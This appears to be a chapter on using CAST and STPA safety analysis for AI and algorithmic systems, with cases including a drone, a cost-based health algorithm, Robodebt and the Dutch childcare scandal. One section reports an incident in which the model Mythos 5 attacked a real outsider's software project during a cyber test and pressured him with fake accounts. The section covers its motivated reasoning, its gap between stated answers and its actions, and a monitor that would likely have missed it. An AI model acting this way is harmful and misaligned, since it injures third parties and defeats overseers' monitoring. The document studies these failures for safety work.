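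A simulated delivery drone shows how hard it is to tell a flawed process model from a flawed decision rule. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, trained the drone by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. With one tree in the way and no wind, the drone reached the other side in all 20 test runs, but it broke the rule to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The researchers then added a penalty for flying too close, which treats the problem as a flaw in the decision rule. They may be right, but a drone that misjudged its distance from the tree could have flown the same paths.

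Language models are harder to investigate because they usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can act differently in the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An investigator who reads only one of those nine transcripts may settle on a cause that was equally present in the 34 runs in which the model stayed within scope.

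The reasoning in an agent's logs is not a reliable process model, for the reason given earlier, even though it reads like one in plain English. Investigators have a similar problem with human witnesses, who can sincerely misreport why they did something. In both cases, investigators can compare the stated reasons with the evidence available at the time and with what happened next.

### Do the methods transfer to systems specified by examples?

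*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for STAMP in general, asking whether the tools need to change because AI systems are "often specified inductively rather than procedurally", meaning that engineers supply examples instead of writing rules. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) In the case of the English chemical reactor, an investigator could read the computer's specification and see that it had no rule linking the catalyst valve to the cooling water, but a trained network has no such document to check for gaps.

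Kroll and colleagues leave the question open, but they don't think AI is exceptional, because any complex and poorly understood system can behave unexpectedly. They argue that people can analyse risk in the whole system without relying on a particular breakdown into components. If so, most of a CAST analysis stays the same, including the losses, the hazards, and the managers and regulators above the network. The doubt applies mostly to what the analyst writes about the network itself. Kroll and colleagues also warn that a more detailed model makes it easier to mistake a passed STAMP analysis for a safe system. Drawing a neural network with a neat box marked "process model" carries this risk.

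*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts, such as cars, ships and robots. According to its summary table, 14 of the papers used the method without modification. All 31 treated a whole component as the smallest unit, so none looked inside a network. Analysts can therefore complete an STPA with the network as a single box, but the survey does not show that they found the hazards that mattered.

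The two adaptations that go further, RL-STPA and Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA, keep STPA's way of defining losses and hazards but change how the analyst models the learned controller. An STPA analyst only needs to list the plausible ways a dangerous command could arise, but a CAST analyst has to find out which of them occurred.

### Drawing the network as a sensor

The question is easier to answer when a network only outputs detections and conventional software combines them into an estimate of the surroundings. The analyst can then draw the network as a sensor and place the process model in the conventional software. Uber's car was arranged roughly this way.

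Other designs keep all the system's information in one place. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, studied software that changes its own configuration while running. In the standard design they used, separate components monitor, analyse, plan and carry out the changes, and all of them draw on a common store of knowledge, which Diemert and Weber treat as a shared process model. An investigator with a copy of the store from the time of a loss could compare it with reality item by item.

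A logged estimate is much better evidence than an inference from behaviour, but it leaves the network's own errors unexplained, as it did in Tempe. The approach also works only if the system has an estimator. If an analyst draws one for a network that maps images directly to commands, the diagram will include a component that the system doesn't have.

A language-model agent's process model is partly readable. When a long task produces more text than the language model can process at once, the surrounding software typically has it write a summary and continue from that. Investigators can read this summary and edit it to see how the agent's behavior changes. However, the language model may interpret the summary in ways they cannot see from the text.

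### Describing only inputs and outputs

Analysts can also choose not to guess what happened inside the network. In July 2023, the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Bowers and Thomas applied STPA before the flight. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the flight as the first test in which machine-learning agents flew an aircraft of this class. The networks computed their actions from observations of the aircraft's state, its safety limits and external entities.

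A list of inputs like this can partly replace a list of process model variables. The analyst doesn't know how the network uses the aircraft's position, but can ask what would happen if the position were wrong, late or missing. After an accident, investigators can check the same inputs against the flight data. If every input was correct, they have ruled out bad feedback and narrowed the problem to the network.

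Describing a network from outside can also be enough to design a safeguard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a neural network paired with run-time assurance, separate software that can override unsafe commands. Engineers can write the rules for this software without knowing why the network issues a command. The safeguard is another controller, so it can cause harm too. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products with machine-learning parts, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

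RL-STPA turns this outside view into a series of experiments. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the drone's mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then tested obstacle avoidance in increasingly strong simulated wind:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of a constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is generous, since the drone sometimes failed at that wind speed and broke the separation rule even in still air. A perfect score in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. They added windy stages to the training but did not report whether these helped.

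Suppose such a drone hit a tree in a wind of 9 metres per second. The experiments would support a finding that somebody let it fly in conditions it could not handle, and the investigator could then ask who set the limit and what they knew. The experiments would not show whether the network had estimated the drone's drift wrongly or reacted wrongly to a correct estimate. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can find statistical links between conditions and failures but have only a limited causal understanding of the network's decisions.

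### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to identify what a network's internal values represent. A common technique is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those values whether, for example, a person is ahead. If the probe works on new examples, the network holds that information in some form. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can alter the relevant values and see whether its action changes.

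This is the closest a CAST analyst can currently get to reading a process model variable. Suppose a car did not brake, and its network's internal values just before the crash matched those for a person ahead. Investigators would have reason to look for the flaw in the decision rule rather than in perception. But a probe can only detect facts that somebody thought to test for. The technique also requires the network's weights and the recorded inputs, which a company may not share with outsiders.

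DeepSTPA is a different way to examine the network's internals. It extends the control structure to the network's layers. Qi and colleagues applied it to an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. The dangers they listed included that a layer could process the image too coarsely and extract too little information, and that the network's estimate of an action's value could differ from the true value.

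The value estimates could be more useful to an investigator. This type of network, a deep Q-network, estimates how much future reward to expect from each possible action. If the car logged these estimates, investigators could see whether the value for braking was slightly or far below the value for continuing. They still would not know which obstacle, if any, had influenced the estimates.

Qi and colleagues judged DeepSTPA more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but also slower, costlier and more complex. They evaluated their own method by comparing it with someone else's earlier analysis of emergency braking. Analyzing a diagram with more parts will almost always produce a longer list of dangers, so the comparison does not show that the extra items explain real accidents. The layer descriptions are also far from being a process model. An image filter of the wrong size may explain why a network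 missed something, but investigators would first need to establish that the network missed it.

### Asking the people who trained and approved it

Investigators can interview the people who built and released the network, even if they can learn little about the network itself. Those people's mental models of it may be wrong in ways that explain the loss. Investigators can ask them which situations they expected the network to handle, which test results persuaded them, and what they thought would happen outside those situations. DeepSTPA adds controllers for each stage of development, whereas 29 of the 31 papers in Qi and colleagues' survey had modelled only the system's operation.

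This line of inquiry leads investigators to people who can make changes, and it requires no theory about the network's internal state. On its own, however, it can produce the same finding for every incident, that developers should have tested more. To make a specific recommendation, investigators need some idea of what the network responded to. The network's training, covered in the next section, can explain part of this.

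### Testing a suspected belief by replay

Investigators can also test whether a suspected wrong belief caused an action by correcting the belief and running the situation again. If the belief was the cause, the action should change. The test requires the same version of the model, a safe simulation, and enough runs to account for random variation.

AISI did this after an incident in July 2026. It was testing whether models could find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, under deliberately permissive conditions that UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes as open internet access with some safety filters disabled. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in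 AISI’s incident* (2026).

During the test, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation is a flawed process model, meaning that the model mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Their report is not a CAST analysis, so the CAST reading of its results here is a reconstruction.

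The replay worked as follows:

1. The researchers stopped the original transcript just before a key step in the attack and had the usual software summarise the work so far.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They did this for every run.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in various ways that the target was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was live.
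4. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, in a simulation with no internet connection. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within scope.

With about four of the clarifications in place, the model became more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, where "continued" includes preparing a further step. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done, it still continued in three of 25 trials.

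### What the replay rules out

Supplying the missing facts did not reduce the attacks, so missing information alone does not explain them. Labeling real people more clearly in an agent's notes would probably not have prevented this incident. The word "personas" was also not needed to keep the attack going, because the researchers had removed it from every trial. A small effect remains possible, since 25 attacks in 25 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.

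The replay also shows that the model's answer to a direct question was a poor guide to its behaviour. A safety team that only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable could have received the right answer and been wrongly reassured. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

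They found a similar gap in five of the six other Anthropic and OpenAI models they compared. But when they asked whether the target was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models still showed a clear gap.

### What the replay leaves open

During the task, the model may have relied on a different estimate from the one it gave in its answers. In some trials, its reasoning still described the target as simulated even though the summary stated the opposite. In the trials with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also repeated their questions after every turn, and the model answered more and more often that the target was simulated as the attack went on. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in the 25 trials and judged that the observations counted against a link between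 the target and the exercise in 18 trials, were neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

Alternatively, the model may have registered that the target was real but given this too little weight. The effect of the explicit ban is some evidence for this. The clarifications had already described the target as real and out of scope, so the extra section mainly added a prohibition and an instruction to undo earlier actions. The number of trials with attacks fell from all 25 to three. The model was therefore not ignoring the summary, and it responded much more to an order than to facts that should have had the same effect. But the section also repeated those facts more prominently, and the rest of the summary still listed attacking the target among the next steps, so the model may partly have been following a written plan.

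A third possibility is that the goal influenced the estimate, which Järviniemi and colleagues call "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the target was real, all supporting the conclusion that it was simulated. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route must be part of it. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

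If that explanation is right, CAST's usual division between process model and control algorithm does not hold here. A thermostat's set temperature does not bias its temperature reading, but the network's goal may have affected its process model. A corrected fact could then be lost again a few turns later.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it reviewed separate incidents involving its own tests. It found biased reasoning, in which its models disregarded or misread signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In CAST terms, the bias is a flaw in the process model and the recklessness one in the control algorithm. The AISI replay cannot show how much each contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its task, but they lacked the information about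 training to check this.

The replay also differed from the original incident in that it was a simulation. If Mythos 5 had detected this, its claim that the target was simulated would have been correct. It considered the possibility of simulated tool responses in only 9% of trials, so detection probably doesn't explain the main result. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised simulations too often.

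This problem could make replays less useful for newer models. In a wider AISI test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The later models were much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

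### Recording the result in a CAST analysis

The process-model entry for Mythos 5 should keep observations separate from inferences. An analyst could write that the model's reasoning described the target as simulated, that the available evidence did not support this, and that correcting the facts in replays did not stop the attack. The entry should mark as unknown whether the model acted on a false estimate or disregarded a true one. Writing "the model thought the target was fake" would present the model's own explanation as a finding.

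The uncertainty also affects the controllers above the model. Some companies monitor agents with software that reads their written reasoning, so this reasoning is a form of feedback. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the invalid reasoning made the actions look acceptable. An error in the model's reasoning can pass into the process model of whoever supervises it. A CAST team would need to ask what else the supervisors could see, such as the agent's network traffic. AISI's security team discovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers.

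Some recommendations can be made without determining what the model believed. AISI's cyber tests no longer enable internet access by default, and the institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. A barrier between the agent and the real internet would have stopped this attack whether the model was mistaken about its target or indifferent to it.

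## Training data and the training process in the control structure

Even when investigators can't read a network's process model, they can often find out what its developers trained it to do and on which data. To use this information in a CAST analysis, they have to decide where data and training belong in the control structure. Published analyses of AI systems differ on where to place them.

### Why data is not a controller

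The people who handle training data are controllers because they meet Ashby's four conditions for control, which include having a goal. They decide which records to collect or discard, how to label them and what the model should predict. Those decisions are control actions, and they can be unsafe. For example, a team might leave out a group of patients, or keep using old records after medical practice has changed. The data itself, such as a file of insurance claims, meets none of the four conditions. People often make it sound like a controller when they say that a model behaved badly "because of the data".

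In their study of the sepsis prediction system, Rismani and colleagues drew the dataset as a controlled process, with the data collection team, the data processing team and the hospital's database manager as its controllers. One possible unsafe control action was the processing team selecting the wrong clinical variables. In their DeepSTPA diagrams, Qi and colleagues use the same solid arrow for human commands, messages and data, so a dataset passing from one stage to the next looks like an order. The first approach is more useful after an incident because an investigator can ask a person why they discarded some records.

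*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* uses a looser definition, in which any component that enforces a constraint is a controller. This would reasonably include an automatic check that rejects faulty training records, since the check makes a decision. But the definition also includes redundant sensors, which is a problem because the analyst has to explain why each controller's decisions made sense at the time, and sensors don't make decisions.

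### The training run as a control loop

A training run is much more like a controller than data is. In supervised training, developers supply examples, each with an input and a label, which is the answer the model should give. Software called an optimiser then adjusts the model's weights. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe three steps that repeat:

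1. The model computes an output for each example.
2. The software measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and works backwards through the network to find out how each weight affects this error.
3. The optimiser changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

Machine-learning engineers call the error the "loss", which has nothing to do with a loss in STAMP. The formula for the third step is:

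new weight = old weight − η × g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the error rises as the weight increases. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's medical costs next year, in thousands of dollars, by multiplying the number of hospital stays by a single weight. The weight is 3 and the patient had two stays, so the model predicts 6, but the label is 10. The squared error is 16, and its gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the weight to 4.6 and the prediction to 9.2. The next step brings the prediction to 9.84. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 15.6, and each later step would move the prediction further from 10.

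The table translates this loop into STAMP's terms. The translation is a reconstruction, not part of a published CAST analysis.

| Part of a control loop | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|
| Controlled process | The model |
| Controller | The optimiser |
| Goal | A small error on the labelled examples |
| Control action | A change to the weights |
| Feedback | The error and its gradient |
| Process model | The gradient, as an estimate of what a small change would do |
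| Control algorithm | The update formula |

Control theorists already view training similarly. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) represents gradient descent, the method described above, as a feedback system and treats designing an optimiser as equivalent to designing a controller.

This loop's weak point is its feedback, which comes from stored labels. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021), by contrast, describes an optimiser that is connected to a physical plant and uses measurements of the plant's actual output. An optimiser working from stored labels makes no new measurements. If the patient above needed $15,000 of care but received only $10,000, the optimiser would still steer the prediction towards $10,000, and the error would still fall almost to zero. The thermostat with its sensor above a radiator had the same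 problem.

The loop also ends when training ends. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training a network as designing an open-loop control, in which the weights are set in advance and steer every input through the layers without correction. Once developers release a model with fixed weights, nobody receives an error signal from its use unless someone arranges to collect one.

### Three ways to draw training

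An analyst could draw the training data as feedback, the training run as an automated controller, or the development organisation as the controller, and the choice affects what they investigate.

| What the analyst draws | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Data as feedback from the population to the developers | Missing groups, delays, and differences between the records and reality | Who chose the records and the label |
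| The training run as an automated controller of the model | The target, the error measure and the settings | The people who chose them, and everything after release |
| The development organisation as controller of the model | Decisions, alternatives, deadlines and missing expertise | How a decision turned into the model's behaviour |

Drawing data as feedback fits Leveson's definition well, because developers learn about the state of the process from the records. It also encourages the investigator to ask what happened between a patient falling ill and a record appearing in the dataset. Drawing the training run as a controller helps to explain how a model can perform well in training and still be unsafe. But it can also make the optimiser seem at fault, even though it applied its formula correctly to the target it was given.

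The development organisation should appear in almost every diagram, because only people can choose a different target. DeepSTPA's examples of unsafe control actions by developers include a reward that omits secondary goals and a wrong training setting. Qi and colleagues call these human errors, but a CAST analyst would also have to ask why the developers made them.

These drawings can be combined, with the organisation at the top giving the training run its target and the data arriving as feedback from the population. Under Leveson's rule about adding controllers, the training run is worth a separate box only if the target or a setting helps to explain the loss, as the target does in the next case.

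### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Walsh and Schulker's study of entry 124 in the AI Incident Database is one of the few published CAST analyses of an AI incident. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. The developers of one widely used algorithm trained it on past insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs as a *proxy*, or stand-in, for medical need.

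This can be unsafe even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose patients with good access to care cost $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, patients with poor access cost $1,200 because they receive less treatment, and the programme has two places.

| Patient | Access to care | Chronic conditions | Actual and predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 5 | $10,000 |
| B | Good | 4 | $8,000 |
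| C | Poor | 6 | $7,200 |
| D | Poor | 3 | $3,600 |

The programme accepts A and B, although C is the sickest. The model's error is zero, so more data or longer training would not change this decision. Checking whether the model gives equally expensive patients the same prediction would not change it either, because the model already does. But among patients with a predicted cost of $6,000, those with good access to care have three conditions and those with poor access have five.

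*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a real health system. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

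The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, but this didn't help because the costs already differed by race. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

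They also estimated how the disparity affected access. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study measured illness and access, but not how many people became sicker or died because they missed a place. The loss in the published CAST is death or injury, so the evidence for the hazard is stronger than the evidence for the loss.

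### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give that group's share of all patients' costs and conditions.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
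| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is strong evidence that the target caused much of the disparity. It also weakens the argument that total cost was the right target for a programme partly meant to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that lead to expensive emergency care. A hospital trying to prevent those expenses would have done better to predict avoidable costs, which would also have included more Black patients.

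The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing model design but changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

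### Why each controller acted as it did

Walsh and Schulker analyse four controllers. The table gives their account of what each did and why.

| Controller | Role in the loss | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Chose an imperfect proxy | Limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure available, no feedback after deployment |
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted the proxy | The model was a black box, no feedback after deployment |
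| Doctors | Did not assign patients with complex needs | The model assigned patients automatically, doctors trusted it, doctors shared its bias |
| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims, not future needs |

The engineers' unsafe control action was choosing total cost as the target. The manufacturer could probably have used chronic conditions in training instead, since it was able to count them in its own data when it checked the later study's results. The engineers probably chose cost because it looked sensible. It was easy to find in claims data, closely correlated with health, and used by the rest of the industry. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so the engineers had feedback before deployment, but on the wrong measure. Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews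 or documents to support their claim that the engineers had limited awareness, so it should remain a question for investigators.

The administrators were responsible for distributing medical resources effectively. If they took a "risk score" to mean medical need, their process model was wrong, and the name encouraged the error. An investigator would need to know what the manufacturer told them about the model's target. Calling the model a "black box" would only partly explain the error, because people can ask what a model predicts without understanding its weights. The published analysis also doesn't identify who chose the two thresholds or the number of places, which determined how many patients missed out.

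The evidence about the doctors is harder to interpret. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation where doctors enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

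These results show that the doctors did little to correct the disparity, but not that they shared the algorithm's bias. Their choices may have reflected the information they received, which included insurance claims as well as health records. Enrolment also depended on other rules, such as those about the patient's clinic and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. There is also no direct evidence that the doctors trusted the scores.

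The algorithm's process model was a predicted cost for each patient, and its control algorithm was to rank patients by that cost. The prediction was accurate and the ranking worked as designed. The flaw was in the specification, as it was with the computer in the English chemical reactor. Unlike the networks in the previous section, this model's behaviour is fairly easy to explain without looking inside it, because the researchers knew its target and had its inputs and outputs.

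### How much authority the algorithm had

Walsh and Schulker write that patients with the highest scores were automatically enrolled, and in their diagram the algorithm has the control action "Enroll, release". Obermeyer and colleagues write more cautiously that the hospital automatically *identified* those patients for enrolment, although their charts label the threshold "Defaulted into program". Only 1.3% of the observations in their sample were of enrolled patients, while by definition 3% of scores are above the 97th-percentile threshold, so most of the patients above it can't have been enrolled.

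Walsh and Schulker list the algorithm's high authority as a flaw in the control structure. They suggest alternatives such as giving doctors a recommendation, or using the model to audit doctors' decisions, but note that these would work only if doctors did not share the algorithm's bias. If doctors and eligibility rules already decided most cases, giving doctors the final say would also change less than one would expect from the diagram. An investigator should follow a sample of patients from score to enrolment and record who could stop or change the decision at each point.

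### The missing feedback after deployment

According to the published analysis, engineers, administrators and doctors all lacked feedback about the model's performance in use. The analysis suggests monitoring the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. This is much better than monitoring cost, because a team that compared predicted and actual costs by race would have found close agreement and concluded that the algorithm was fair. More frequent cost comparisons would only have reinforced that mistaken belief.

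The suggested measure should be broken down by race and score, because an average for everyone in the programme would not show that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The team would therefore need to record race for monitoring, even though the model doesn't use it. The measure should also cover patients outside the programme, since the hazard concerns people who missed out. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the disparity because they had scores and health records for patients on both sides of the threshold.

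Walsh and Schulker also identify a coordination problem. Doctors and administrators knew about patients' circumstances but not how the model assigned scores, while the engineers knew how they had built the model but knew less about the patients. A doctor who knew that the score predicted cost might have recognised that some sick patients rarely received expensive care. This is plausible, but doctors at several hospitals would have had to learn what the model predicted and report their concerns to an outside company. The published diagram has no feedback arrow for such reports, so an investigator should find out whether doctors had any way to make them.

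### What the published diagram leaves out

The diagram has five boxes: patient populations, the algorithm, doctors, administrators and machine-learning engineers. "Historic claims" and "Training" appear only as labels on the connections between the boxes. This shows that the engineers relied on claims, but it makes the claims look like a direct record of patients' health.

A claim exists only after a patient has sought care, a doctor has provided it, and someone has billed an insurer, so care that a patient needed but didn't get leaves no claim. The diagram should therefore show claims as feedback that passes through the health-care system, with a note that they measure treatment and cost. Doctors belong on this path because their earlier treatment decisions helped to produce the data. Including the path would show that unequal access affected the algorithm's target before any engineer started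 work. Models whose own decisions shape their later training data, covered in the next section, would need another arrow.

The diagram also uses the label "Clinical data" for the information used in operation. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs. Claims therefore supplied both the training labels and the input for each new score. An analyst who assumed the algorithm received full clinical records might wrongly conclude that it had a measure of health independent of claims.

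The single box for patient populations is also a problem, because the manufacturer trained the algorithm on national data and the hospital applied it to its own patients. These populations should have separate boxes, since a model can work better for one than for the other. In this case, the difference between them was probably not the main cause of the bias, because the manufacturer found the same bias in its national data.

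Finally, the diagram doesn't separate the manufacturer from the health system that used its product. The engineers could change the target but didn't see the patients. The administrators could stop using the product or change how doctors used the scores, but couldn't retrain it. The diagram also omits the manufacturer's managers, who may have decided which targets the engineers could consider. With separate boxes for the two organisations, an investigator could ask what the manufacturer disclosed about the target before the sale, and what the hospital checked before it relied on the scores.

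## Flaws across the whole structure: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

In the fourth step of a CAST analysis, investigators look for systemic factors, which are weaknesses that affected several controllers at once. They compare the entries from the third step to find recurring problems and mismatched assumptions. For example, if three controllers each relied on another to make the same check, each entry may look reasonable alone, and investigators will notice the gap only when they compare the entries.

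The table gives five common factors, with examples from earlier cases.

| Factor | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Did controllers who shared a task know what the others were doing? | Comair relied on an airport broadcast that left out some local notices |
| Information systems | Did signs of trouble reach someone who could act on them? | Most Cruise managers received evidence of the dragging after they had settled on their account |
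| Safety culture | What did people expect to happen if they raised a concern? | Uber's operators had no authority to stop testing |
| Outside pressure | Which budgets, deadlines or political demands narrowed people's choices? | Bhopal's managers switched off refrigeration to save money |
| Drift over time | Which assumptions were once true but no longer held? | Moerdijk's catalyst changed after the tests that had shown it was safe |

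A factor such as "poor safety culture" belongs in the findings only if the investigator can point to decisions it affected, because almost any organisation could be described that way after an accident.

Government benefit systems are good cases for this step because much of the harm came from the way institutions dealt with one another.

### Three mechanisms in the Dutch scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay money they had received for childcare. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applies STPA, not CAST, to the administration's main processes during that period and identifies three mechanisms.

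The first was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could add and update warnings about people in one central database, and each followed its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered, changed or acted on a warning. The divisions also changed their procedures independently, which reduced the quality of the data and of later decisions based on it. A control diagram would show several controllers with arrows to the same database and nobody responsible for the whole.

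The second was a *runaway feedback loop*, in which a process amplifies its own effects. The tax administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once somebody was on the list, risk models flagged any warning associated with that person and sent it to a caseworker. Being on the list therefore led to more checks and a greater chance of a wrong finding of fraud. Until 2019, the administration also used data from the list to train and test these models.

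Such a loop can mislead a model. Suppose 5% of people make a mistake in their claims, whether or not they are on the list. Caseworkers check all 1,000 people on the list and 100 of 1,000 similar people who are not on it. They find 50 mistakes in the first group and five in the second. If the training data treat unchecked claims as correct, the model will rate people on the list as ten times as likely to make mistakes and send caseworkers more of them. Training only on the people caseworkers checked would give 5% for both groups, but it would not remove errors in the caseworkers' decisions.

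Enbergs and colleagues do not report how the administration labelled people it had not checked, or how strong the amplification was, so a CAST team would need the training records to find out. The team should also draw an arrow from the caseworkers' decisions back to the training data, and ask what could have interrupted the loop, such as random checks of people who were not on the list. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, so the team would need to ask who could remove them and on what grounds.

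The third mechanism was a mismatch between mental models. When people unknowingly submitted a faulty return, the administration by default marked their cases with a box called "1x1" before anyone assessed them. The mark meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and believed it meant verified fraud, so they treated these people as ineligible for a personal payment plan. Telling the staff to be more careful would not have helped, because they applied their rule correctly to a mark they had misunderstood.

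Enbergs and colleagues describe the three mechanisms as identical to known problems in system safety. The match supports using system safety methods on benefit systems, but analysts who start with a list of known problems are also likely to find them. The short paper does not explain why the divisions had different standards or who misinformed the debt collectors. An investigator using CAST would ask these questions next.

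*Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024), the earlier thesis behind this work, proposes a way to detect drift. An organisation writes down the assumptions on which its safety depends and regularly checks whether they still hold. For the "1x1" box, it could periodically ask debt collectors what the mark meant. Enbergs evaluated the proposal in a workshop but not in a working benefits system, so its effect on real errors is unknown.

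### How Robodebt created a debt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover benefit overpayments by comparing tax and benefit records. It began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016, and continued in various forms until late 2019. Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis of it. The closest published work includes *Robodebt*, a socio-technical case study of the scheme as an information systems failure.

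The analysis below is therefore a reconstruction, based mainly on the 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers. The law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers most of the report's chapters.

The loss was income wrongly taken, and the hazard was the agency collecting money from people who did not owe it. Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

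A hypothetical worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and is unemployed for the second half. Under simplified benefit rules, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the 13 fortnights of work | A$2,000 each | A$1,000 each |
| Earnings in the 13 fortnights of unemployment | A$0 each | A$1,000 each |
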